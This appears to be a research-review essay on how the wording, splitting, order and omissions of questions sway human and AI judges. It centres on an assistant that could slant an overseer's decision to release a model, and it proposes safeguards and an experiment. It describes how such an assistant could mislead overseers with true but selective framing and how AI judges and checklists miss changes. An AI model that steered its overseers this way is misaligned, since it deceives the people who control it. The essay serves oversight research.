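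Expertise gives less reliable protection. Tversky and Kahneman found the disease effect in university faculty and physicians as well as students. Silber and colleagues found that adding "freedom" had less effect on highly educated people, perhaps because they had already thought of it. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers on a version of the disease problem and on moral dilemmas presented in different orders. The philosophers were no less affected than other academics. Those who said they knew about such effects, or had expertise on the issue, did no better. Making philosophers wait and telling them to consider other ways of describing the case did not help either. Knowing the subject well enough to have a settled answer, as in Fox and Clemen's studies, may protect people more than general training in reasoning.

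### How large a shift to expect

The pooled results for the disease problem and the reporters question suggest that an equivalent rewording or a change of order can shift a group's answers by 15 to 30 percentage points when opinion is fairly evenly divided. A 30-point gap means at least 30 percent of people would have answered differently if given the other version. An overseer who is close to undecided, sees only one version and has no fixed standard for the answer might have a similar chance of answering differently. The chance is probably much lower for most rewordings, since these two effects are famous partly because they are large. Where people already lean strongly one way, as they did on speeches against religion, a shift of zero to 8 points is more likely.

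Leaving out options or causes can distort answers more. The list of job preferences moved answers by 38 points, and people given the shortened fault tree failed to account for about a third of the total probability. Splitting a danger into parts and adding up the estimates might raise its judged probability by 15 or 20 points. That would matter a good deal to an overseer whose estimate was close to the acceptable limit, but little to one who thought the model clearly too dangerous to release.

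These figures come from experiments that mostly changed one feature at a time, usually without searching for the most persuasive version. An assistant chooses the wording, the split, the order and the omissions together. The effects of these choices might cancel out if the assistant made them carelessly, but they would be more likely to add up if it had learned which versions a particular overseer tends to approve.

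## What experiments show about AI systems

The human experiments used questions that researchers had written, so they don't show what happens when an AI assistant writes them. A researcher could test this by giving many overseers the same question and evidence, varying only how the assistant restated or split the question, and comparing their conclusions. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Existing experiments provide indirect evidence, because they vary something related, such as the suggestions in a search box, the choice of true facts, or the answer itself.

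### Changing the question

*No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) has the set-up closest to an AI assistant restating a question. In that study, 456 people wrote a new framing of a problem, some by themselves and others with AI help. Fifteen expert designers then rated 280 of the framings without knowing how people had produced them. The ratings showed no evidence that AI help improved the framings. But the experts judged only the framings, not the conclusions people might draw from them.

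An overseer who receives a restatement needs to know whether it keeps the original meaning, and a company may well leave that check to another AI model. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested models in this role. Kaliutau took 80 short passages and changed the strength of one claim in each, for example by turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". An AI model then reworded the rest of each passage but left the altered sentence as it was. Four AI judges decided whether each result meant the same as the original, and the correct answer was always no because the claim had been changed.

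| Judge | Wrongly approved: one change, rest untouched | Wrongly approved: rest reworded | Wrongly approved: rest reworded, judge has a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The altered sentence was the same in all three columns, but every judge missed it more often when the text around it was new. If a test report said that the safeguards usually hold and an assistant changed only "usually" to "always", most of these judges would probably catch the change, but they would be more likely to miss it if the assistant had rewritten the whole page.

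Some judges identified the change but still approved it. DeepSeek's model rejected a passage in which "often" had become "always", then accepted the reworded version and described the change as minor. The checklist, which told judges to check for changes in features such as certainty, frequency and scope, made it reject that version too. However, with the checklist, GLM's model also rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only the heading was different.

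Kaliutau planted these changes, so the figures measure how well AI models check restatements, not how often restatements go wrong. The rewriting model had instructions to keep every claim and qualification, but a review of 24 of its rewrites found a possible further shift in meaning in 20. This is only a hint of how often that happens, because the sample is small and "possible" is a weak standard, but an overseer should worry about this kind of accidental drift. Such a change can also last, because later readers may see only the approved version. Kaliutau cites a 2014 study of health news in which 81 percent of stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, compared with 18 percent when it had not.

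### Suggesting the next question

Search engines suggest questions before people finish typing their own. The psychologist Robert Epstein has tested whether these suggestions can change opinions as well as searches. In *The Search Suggestion Effect*, Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018) report that negative suggestions draw far more clicks than neutral ones. A search engine that showed negative suggestions for only one of two candidates would therefore send people to different pages about each.

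Epstein wrote in ProMarket that manipulated suggestions could turn an even split among undecided people into a 90 to 10 split after a single search, without any of them realising what had happened. That shift of 40 percentage points would be larger than most effects of wording on human judges.

The figure is Epstein's own summary, and it applies to undecided people. It also combines two influences, because a suggestion changes what people ask and then what they read. An assistant's restatement would do both, so the combination is realistic, but the figure doesn't show how much of the shift came from the question. A shift after one search also doesn't show that the new opinions would have lasted the week.

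Other research suggests that people are warier than this. *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (Information Matters, 2026) describes interviews in which users saw suggestions as the output of an opaque system, not as neutral, and often asked for tools to block or filter them. However, someone who distrusts suggestions in general can still fail to notice that a particular one is missing.

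### Misleading people with true facts

An assistant that doesn't change the question can still choose which facts the overseer hears. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this can mislead people. Participants in the United States named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a version of GPT-4o instructed to argue either for or against it. According to an automated fact-check, 91 percent of the theories were false.

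| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, allowed to lie | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only true claims | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Telling the model to be truthful removed almost two thirds of its power to promote a conspiracy theory and hardly affected its power to debunk one. This result is encouraging for honesty rules, but the average of 4.6 points combines two kinds of conversation. In about 15 percent of conversations, the model did not make the case for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate information. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did make the case, it kept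 64 percent of the effect it had when it was free to lie.

Belief still rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, so the false claims that remained may explain only some of the effect. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model probably misled people with true claims, which is called paltering, by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context and putting true claims side by side to imply something false. A judge who checks claims one at a time would approve nearly all of them, so decomposition gives little protection here unless someone also judges what the claims imply together.

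The researchers intended the shift in belief, and participants do not seem to have recognised the chatbot as slanted. In the two studies where the model could lie, they rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as no more biased than the one that debunked it, and they thought its arguments were better. The studies do not show whether the new beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected the false claims in the same session. In those two studies, the correction reduced belief to below its starting level. Paltering may be harder to undo with a correction, since there are few false claims to rebut.

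Costello and colleagues also tested four newer models from different companies and let them invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points, so a developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of request.

In that study, people were more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed. None of the three models that raised belief in the theory produced a statistically significant rise in the proportion of people who would share a post supporting it. An overseer who has to sign a release might be similarly cautious. But the participants were deciding whether to repeat a doubtful claim, while an overseer with three correct yes answers may see nothing doubtful in signing.

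### A goal without an instruction to mislead

In the conspiracy experiments, the model was told to persuade. A more ordinary case is an assistant whose operator wants a certain result, like a company that would prefer to release its model on time. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 160 invented scenarios of this kind, such as a bank that wants customers to buy a financial product. Each model received three facts in favour of the decision and three against it, and wrote a short summary for the person who had to decide, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions that mentioned the institution's goal. The instructions never told the model to mislead anyone or how to pursue the goal.

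The models included over 98 percent of both favourable and unfavourable facts with or without the goal, but the goal changed how they presented them. There were three facts on each side, which make nine pairs of a favourable fact and an unfavourable one. With the goal, the favourable fact came first in about one more of the nine pairs on average. The goal also made the wording more favourable, by roughly as much as if one in five mentions of a fact had gone from neutral to slanted. For example, a summary might describe a possible cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". The change in wording was significant for all 12 models, and the change in order was significant for 11.

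This is some of the best evidence that an assistant's choices add up to a consistent slant. The changes mostly went the same way even though nobody asked for a slant. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably less slanted. The slant was strongest in scenarios about the media, the workplace and finance, and close to zero for most models in legal ones. Giannouris and colleagues suggest that legal writing may prompt models to be more precise.

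The scores measure the summaries, not readers' decisions, so they can't show whether anyone noticed the slant or whether it had a lasting effect. An AI model did the scoring, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

The finding about omissions offers limited reassurance, because a model can easily fit six facts into a summary, but an assistant with hundreds of test results has to leave out most of them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did not limit the chatbot to a short list of facts, and it found a large slant in the chatbot's choice of arguments.

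The order of material can affect readers as well as summaries. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, had 483 people look at a page of search results and listen to an AI-generated podcast on the same controversial topic. Opinions changed more when the podcast came first, and they changed more on moderately controversial topics, such as whether obesity is a disease, than on highly controversial ones like abortion. The researchers chose the order and slant of the material and measured opinions before, between and after the two sources, so the study shows an immediate effect.

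AI systems that read evidence on someone's behalf can also be misled. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that agents often accepted unsupported rumours even though everything they had read was true (*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*).

### Changing the answer

The evidence about AI-written answers is stronger, because researchers can easily add one to a page or leave it out. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words by GPT-4o, at the top or in the middle of the page, which covered only the benefits or only the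 harms. A control group of 396 people saw only the results.

The summaries contained only information that was already in the search results. The table shows how far, in standard deviations, people moved towards the summary's side compared with the control group.

| What the researchers measured | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, such as whether raw milk is good or bad | 0.25 | 0.27 |
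| Intention, such as whether to drink it | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Support for a related policy | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

A shift of 0.25 standard deviations would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. On the six-point scale for attitudes, it was a little under 0.4 points. The effect is modest, but people spent only a few minutes on the study and could have read the other side further down the page. The effect on attitudes is about as large as the pooled effect of question order in the experiment on communist reporters. The topics are too different for a close comparison, but the results suggest that an assistant's questions can matter as well as its answers.

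The summary's position mattered less than the summary itself. A summary of harms moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more when it was at the top than when it was in the middle. For a summary of benefits, the difference was 0.10 and not significant. Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

The researchers deliberately made the summaries one-sided. Participants trusted the summaries about equally whichever side was favoured, which suggests that the slant didn't put them off, though they may still have noticed it. Participants took the survey right after seeing the search page, so the effect may have faded soon afterwards.

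Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, and people who trusted AI more were generally easier to influence. Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI were easier to persuade, in either direction, but frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. An overseer who relies on an assistant every day could both trust AI and use it often, so the two effects could work against each other.

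*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 304 people, varied how detailed and how confident an AI's answers were. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. An overseer who watches for an assistant that sounds too sure of itself may therefore miss the most influential answers.

### When the overseer is an AI model

Researchers can test an AI judge thousands of times on nearly identical questions, and the results are not encouraging.

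In October 2026, news reports said that six chatbots were twice as likely to support a policy if it already existed. The reports covered *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in *Environmental Research Communications*. The chatbots recommended going ahead with a plan about 70 percent of the time when it was already in place and 34 percent when it was new, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

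For ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), researchers wrote 24 scenarios about policy trade-offs. In one, pausing wind turbines while birds migrate would reduce the emissions they save by 1 percent. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when asked whether to repeal an existing pause, the same chatbot said to keep it. The researchers ran every scenario with each percentage from 1 to 100, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, and got 4,800 answers from each chatbot.

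The two versions are not quite equivalent, because there can be good reasons to keep an existing policy. Changing it has downsides, and somebody presumably had a reason for adopting it. But the prompts gave no such reasons, and 36 points is a large difference to attribute to an unstated presumption. An assistant could exploit this bias by asking an AI overseer whether to keep to the planned release date instead of whether to release the model.

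Nobody seems to have intended the bias, and a person who asks only one version of the question cannot notice it. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. Only about 6 percent of the variation in answers came from which chatbot was responding, so a panel of AI judges from different companies would probably share the bias instead of cancelling it out. However, the chatbots' advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias.

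*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem in which a voter's own interest conflicts with the group's. The first version stressed the risk to the individual, and the second stressed cooperation. Each model answered each version 20 times. Models chose the same option in 4.3 percent of answers to the first version and 68.8 percent of answers to the second. This gap of over 64 points is larger than the one in the original disease problem, but it comes from a single pair of questions, and some families of models were much more sensitive to the framing than others.

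The effect also depends on the scenario in which the question is set. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested models on choices described as gains or as losses, in civilian and geopolitical scenarios. For OpenAI's o3, switching between the two descriptions made a clear difference in some civilian scenarios and no significant difference in another. Models that tried to calculate the expected value were not significantly less affected, so telling an AI judge to do this calculation may not be enough to prevent the effect.

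AI judges can also have biases that people lack. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports a study in which models' answers to moral dilemmas depended on whether a question was worded for a yes or a no. People did not show this bias, though they shared, less strongly, the models' preference for doing nothing over acting. An overseer who tests questions only on people could therefore miss wordings that mislead a model.

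One experiment with AI judges isolated a kind of decomposition. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that rated a claim using mixed evidence. They could answer that the evidence conflicted, but they often declared the claim supported or refuted. In a second version, the judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, without giving a verdict. It then judged the claim afresh, using the same instructions and evidence plus its list.

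The list corrected between 42 and 55 percent of these mistakes, depending on the judge, but it also made judges more likely to say that the evidence conflicted when it did not. In one comparison, it removed 17 unjustified verdicts for or against a claim and added 11 unjustified findings of conflict. This only partly supports the hope that splitting a task can make a judge fairer, because much of the improvement came from a general shift towards one answer. The judge also wrote its own list, and an assistant with a stake in the verdict could have chosen what to include if it had been in that role.

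## Safeguards, their costs and how to test them

An overseer can make it harder for an assistant to get away with a wording that suits the assistant, even if the overseer doesn't know the right one. By Dietrich's theorem, a committee can't get this protection from a better voting rule unless it lets one member dictate the result, so the protection has to come from how people choose and check the questions.

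### Answering the original question as well

The easiest safeguard is for the overseer to answer "Is this model safe to release?" directly before reading the sub-questions, so that they can't influence the answer. The overseer then compares this answer with the one the sub-questions produce. On a committee, this would work a little like the straw vote that disrupted one of Levine and Plott's agendas.

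Having people also answer the original question can catch a split that has lost the point of it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split hard questions into about nine subtasks each, and people answered the subtasks it was unsure of. Splitting raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that needed a web search, though the test had only 122 questions across all tasks. It did not improve accuracy on deception. People were supposed to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation, but the model wrote subtasks about the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, and none about deception. People who also answered the original question would at least have considered deception.

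An AI judge that answers a question directly, without splitting it up, can also make mistakes by overlooking what a report leaves out. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges reports on security weaknesses in invented computer systems, and a full inventory of each system. Without a checklist, three Claude models approved every correct report, but they also approved 75 to 100 percent of the reports that left out a serious weakness. With six checks written by a person for each system, the judges caught all the incomplete reports and still passed about 96 percent of the correct ones.

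This safeguard requires one more judgment, which may not be very useful if the question is too big to judge without splitting it.

### Using several restatements or splits

The overseer could also get restatements or splits from several sources that haven't seen one another's work, and answer them all. If the answers differ, the choice of questions probably matters. This catches one source's odd choices but not assumptions they all share. Suppose each of three splits has a 20 percent chance of missing a certain danger. If the sources are independent, there is less than a 1 percent chance that all three miss it. If they all miss the same dangers, the chance is still 20 percent.

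AI models may well make similar mistakes when they split a question into checks. The checks that Claude wrote for Asgari and colleagues' task passed only 2 to 8 percent of correct reports, mostly because they required things nobody had asked for, such as advice on fixing the problem. Claude then wrote test reports to look for faults in its own checks. The checks gave the verdict it intended on at least 71 of 72 tests, and the faulty checks remained. When three Claude models each revised the good, human-written checks, all three made them stricter, though one did so much more slowly. Splits written by people or by another company's model would probably be more independent, but this study doesn't show by how much.

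Restating a question can also change its meaning by accident. The 2025 paper *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* reports that AI paraphrases slightly changed the implied answer unless the model saw the correct answer while writing them. An overseer has no correct answer to supply, so some disagreements will come from these accidental changes. Each extra version also requires another round of judging.

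### Reversing the wording

Most paraphrases keep the direction of a question, so they don't test whether the direction affects the answer. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), GPT-4o mini's forecasts for an event and for its opposite conflicted in 43 percent of cases. Combining its forecasts with those for paraphrased questions didn't lower the rate, which was then 44 percent, but combining them with forecasts for the opposite event, over four rounds, cut it to 9 percent.

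Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 high-stakes decisions, such as whether to have a medical treatment. The prompts came in pairs that stated the same odds differently, for example as a 60 percent chance of a good outcome or a 40 percent chance of not getting it. The advice changed in 32 percent of pairs. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.6 percent of pairs went from yes to no or the reverse. Changes to or from "uncertain" still matter for a decision to release a model, because an uncertain overseer might hold the model back.

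In a follow-up with three of the models, stating both probabilities reduced changes in advice from 34 to 7 percent, about the same rate as when the same prompt was repeated. Telling the models to look past the framing reduced the changes only to 23 percent. *Framing Matters* (2026) similarly describes earlier remedies, including instructions and step-by-step reasoning, as partial or limited to certain settings. Zhang and colleagues point out that consistent advice can still be bad.

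Showing people both wordings may not produce a neutral midpoint. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and death rates leaned towards surgery, as did those who saw only survival rates. People who saw only death rates were less inclined to choose surgery.

Giving a different answer when a question is reworded isn't always a mistake. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* disputes that rational people must always give the same answer to logically equivalent descriptions. One reason might be that a speaker's choice of words often hints at what the speaker knows. An overseer should be wary of such hints from an assistant, though, because it may have chosen the words to persuade.

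Reversing a question roughly doubles the work, while randomising the order of the sub-questions adds almost none. With many judges, randomising lets the effects of order average out. Neither method catches an omitted sub-question. The three release questions could all be reordered or reversed, and still none would cover whether the model recognises tests.

### Letting an opponent propose a question

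An opponent can catch omissions if the rules let it add or replace a question before the overseer answers. The overseer could also use cross-examination to find out what the assistant meant by "safe". This requires a second capable AI system and more of the overseer's time. It also fails if the overseer can't tell a serious objection from a nitpick, so it would make sense to limit the opponent to one or two questions.

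Some recent evidence suggests that people judge claims more accurately after hearing both sides argued. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false. Human judges were right 41 percent of the time before the debate and 58 percent afterwards, while those who questioned a single AI adviser went from 51 to 49 percent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that fall could be chance.

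The result for people is encouraging but less clear than it looks. The debate group started lower, and with fewer than 100 people in each group, the final gap between 58 and 49 percent could easily be chance. As in most earlier debate studies, neither debater could propose a better question.

### Taking the choice of checks away from the assistant

Asgari and colleagues' results show why it matters who chooses the checks. With the same judge and reports, changing the checks moved the share of correct reports that passed from 2 to 100 percent. Changing the judge usually moved it by only a few percentage points.

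The researchers showed the model 36 reports, each labelled only with whether it should pass, and the model used them to revise its own bad checks, so people didn't have to write every check themselves. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 6 percent to over 80 percent. The new list also included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. This question caught every report that left out a danger that whoever wrote the checks hadn't foreseen, whereas the human-written checks had caught none. But when the model later reviewed the list without labels, it deleted the open question in nearly every case as too vague, and the catch rate fell to 25 percent or less. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend freezing checks that come from people or from labelled examples, so that an AI can't remove or rewrite them.

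The result of a check also depends on which text is split. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested AI judges that compared answers with a complete reference answer. Judges that split the answer into claims and checked each one often approved incomplete answers, because everything in them was true. Other judges split the reference and looked for each part of it in the answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1 recognised 16 percent of incomplete answers when it split the answer and 87 percent when it split the reference. Splitting the reference used about 28 percent more text than a single overall judgment.

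The assistant in the release case worked from the headings of the test reports, which is like splitting the answer rather than the question. A list based on the requirements for a safe release would be more likely to expose a missing test, provided somebody knows those requirements.

### Checking at random

An overseer may not have time to check every requirement on a long list. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* offers a method with a guarantee. In its example, an organiser must decide whether an AI's conference schedule is free of conflicts. Before any discussion, the organiser writes down every requirement, for example that no speaker has two sessions at once. The claim that the schedule has no conflicts, the list of requirements and the original records then stay fixed.

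In each round, the organiser picks one of the J requirements at random, asks the AI for the relevant details and checks them against the records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails. If the schedule breaks at least one requirement, each round has at least a 1 in J chance of picking a broken one, and the AI's answer cannot change the records.

Suppose the claim is that an AI model meets all ten requirements in a company's release policy, but the model breaks one. Also assume that the overseer makes no mistakes and draws from the full list every time.

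| Checks passed | Chance that the false claim survives | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 20 | 12% | 8.2 |
| 29 | 4.7% | 21.2 |

Each pass divides the evidence score by 0.9. An overseer who accepts only when the score reaches 20 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever accepting a given false claim. The chance that an accepted claim is false also depends on how many of the claims tested are false.

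The overseer will also want to follow up on suspicious answers, but the assistant may steer these follow-up questions towards harmless topics. To keep the guarantee, the overseer fixes in advance the probability that each question is drawn at random from the list. If that probability is one half, each round has at least a 1 in 20 chance of catching the false claim, even if every follow-up is useless. The assistant sees the question but not how the overseer chose it, so it can't answer carefully only when the question is random. The overseer gives every pass the same, smaller credit, so it now needs 59 passes.

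Mistakes by the overseer weaken the guarantee further. If the overseer does each check correctly only 90 percent of the time, and every mistake lets the claim through, the number of checks needed rises to 66. The 90 percent also has to hold for any answer the assistant might give, including a truthful one with a confusing layout. An overseer who is reliable on average but nearly always misled by one kind of layout has almost no protection. Tiredness may also make later checks less reliable.

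Other mistakes cause the overseer to reject sound claims. To be sure of accepting at least 90 percent of sound claims after 29 checks, the overseer would have to do each check correctly about 99.6 percent of the time, even if the assistant always answered well. Nobody has yet tested whether people can do this.

The method is also inefficient when only one requirement fails, because checking all ten requirements once is quicker than making 29 random draws. With 100 requirements and 90 percent reliability, the overseer needs 332 passes if every question is random, and 1,663 if only a fifth are. Random checks save work when a false claim has to break many requirements. If it must break at least 10 of 100, a careful overseer again needs only 29 draws.

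The guarantee covers only the requirements on the list. If nobody listed the risk that the model recognises tests, passing every check will not reveal it. Whoever wrote the list, rather than the assistant, now decides what gets checked. That is still an improvement if they wrote it before seeing the results and other people could object to it.

### When the direct and split answers disagree

In the release case, suppose the company requires 90 percent confidence that the model is safe. The overseer first answers the original question and puts the probability at 60 percent. The assistant's three sub-questions then all get a correct yes.

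Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) explain in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that contradictory forecasts prove there is an error, even if nobody can tell which forecast is wrong. For example, if a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40 percent chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of those forecasts must be wrong.

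The disagreement about the release is weaker evidence, because both answers can be right. The overseer may doubt that the tests cover enough, or may have answered "yes" to each part despite some doubt. The direct answer could also be wrong, for example if the overseer has just read about another company's accident.

The overseer could then ask how the model might pass all three checks and still be dangerous. If the answer is that it might recognise the tests, the overseer has found a question missing from the list. The rival could make suggestions, and reviewers who hadn't seen the test results could add requirements to the list. If nobody can name a reason, the overseer's doubt deserves less weight, but still some, because people are bad at thinking of causes missing from a list.

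Agreement would be only weak reassurance. The same overseer gave both answers, probably using reports that the same assistant had selected.

### An experiment that would help settle it

Researchers could measure how well an opponent protects a judge by randomly assigning people to four groups:

| Group | What the judges receive |
|---|---|
| Direct | The original question |
| Honest split | Sub-questions from an assistant that tries to be fair |
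| Slanted split | Sub-questions from an assistant that secretly favours one answer but makes only true statements |
| Slanted split with opponent | The same sub-questions, plus a rival that can add or replace one |

All the judges would have the same evidence and total time, and would finish by answering the original question. Each judge would see only one case, because someone who had watched a rival expose a missing question might look for one next time. The researchers would need dozens of cases with known answers, such as security reviews with planted flaws, so that the result didn't depend on one unusual example. Several honest splits of each case would also help. If those led to very different answers, that would show that the choice of questions matters even when no one intends to mislead.

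For every judge, the researchers would pick "safe" or "unsafe" at random as the target answer. In the slanted groups, the assistant would favour that answer. The main outcome would be the share of judges who gave the target answer. In the direct and honest groups, the target would not affect the questions, so about 50 percent of judges should match it by chance. If 60 percent matched it in a slanted group, the slant would have moved about 10 judges in every 100.

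The researchers should also record wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. Asgari and colleagues show that a checklist that rejects nearly everything can be 89 percent accurate if 90 percent of the reports are flawed. It would also help to record the judges' stated probabilities, whether the judges could name a missing question, and whether they gave the same answer a week later.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 60 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each group would need:

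n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385 judges

That makes 1,540 judges in total. The researchers would want to compare the honest split with the direct question, the slanted split with the honest one, and the slanted split with and without an opponent. Allowing for these three comparisons raises the number to about 513 judges per group, or 2,052 in total.

If the opponent removed only half of a 10-point shift, detecting that effect would take more than 1,500 judges in each of the two groups, even before allowing for the other comparisons. A fifth group, whose opponent could dispute the answers but not the questions, would show whether letting the opponent reframe the questions adds anything. AI judges would be much cheaper, but Carro and colleagues' results suggest that they may not respond to an opponent as people do.
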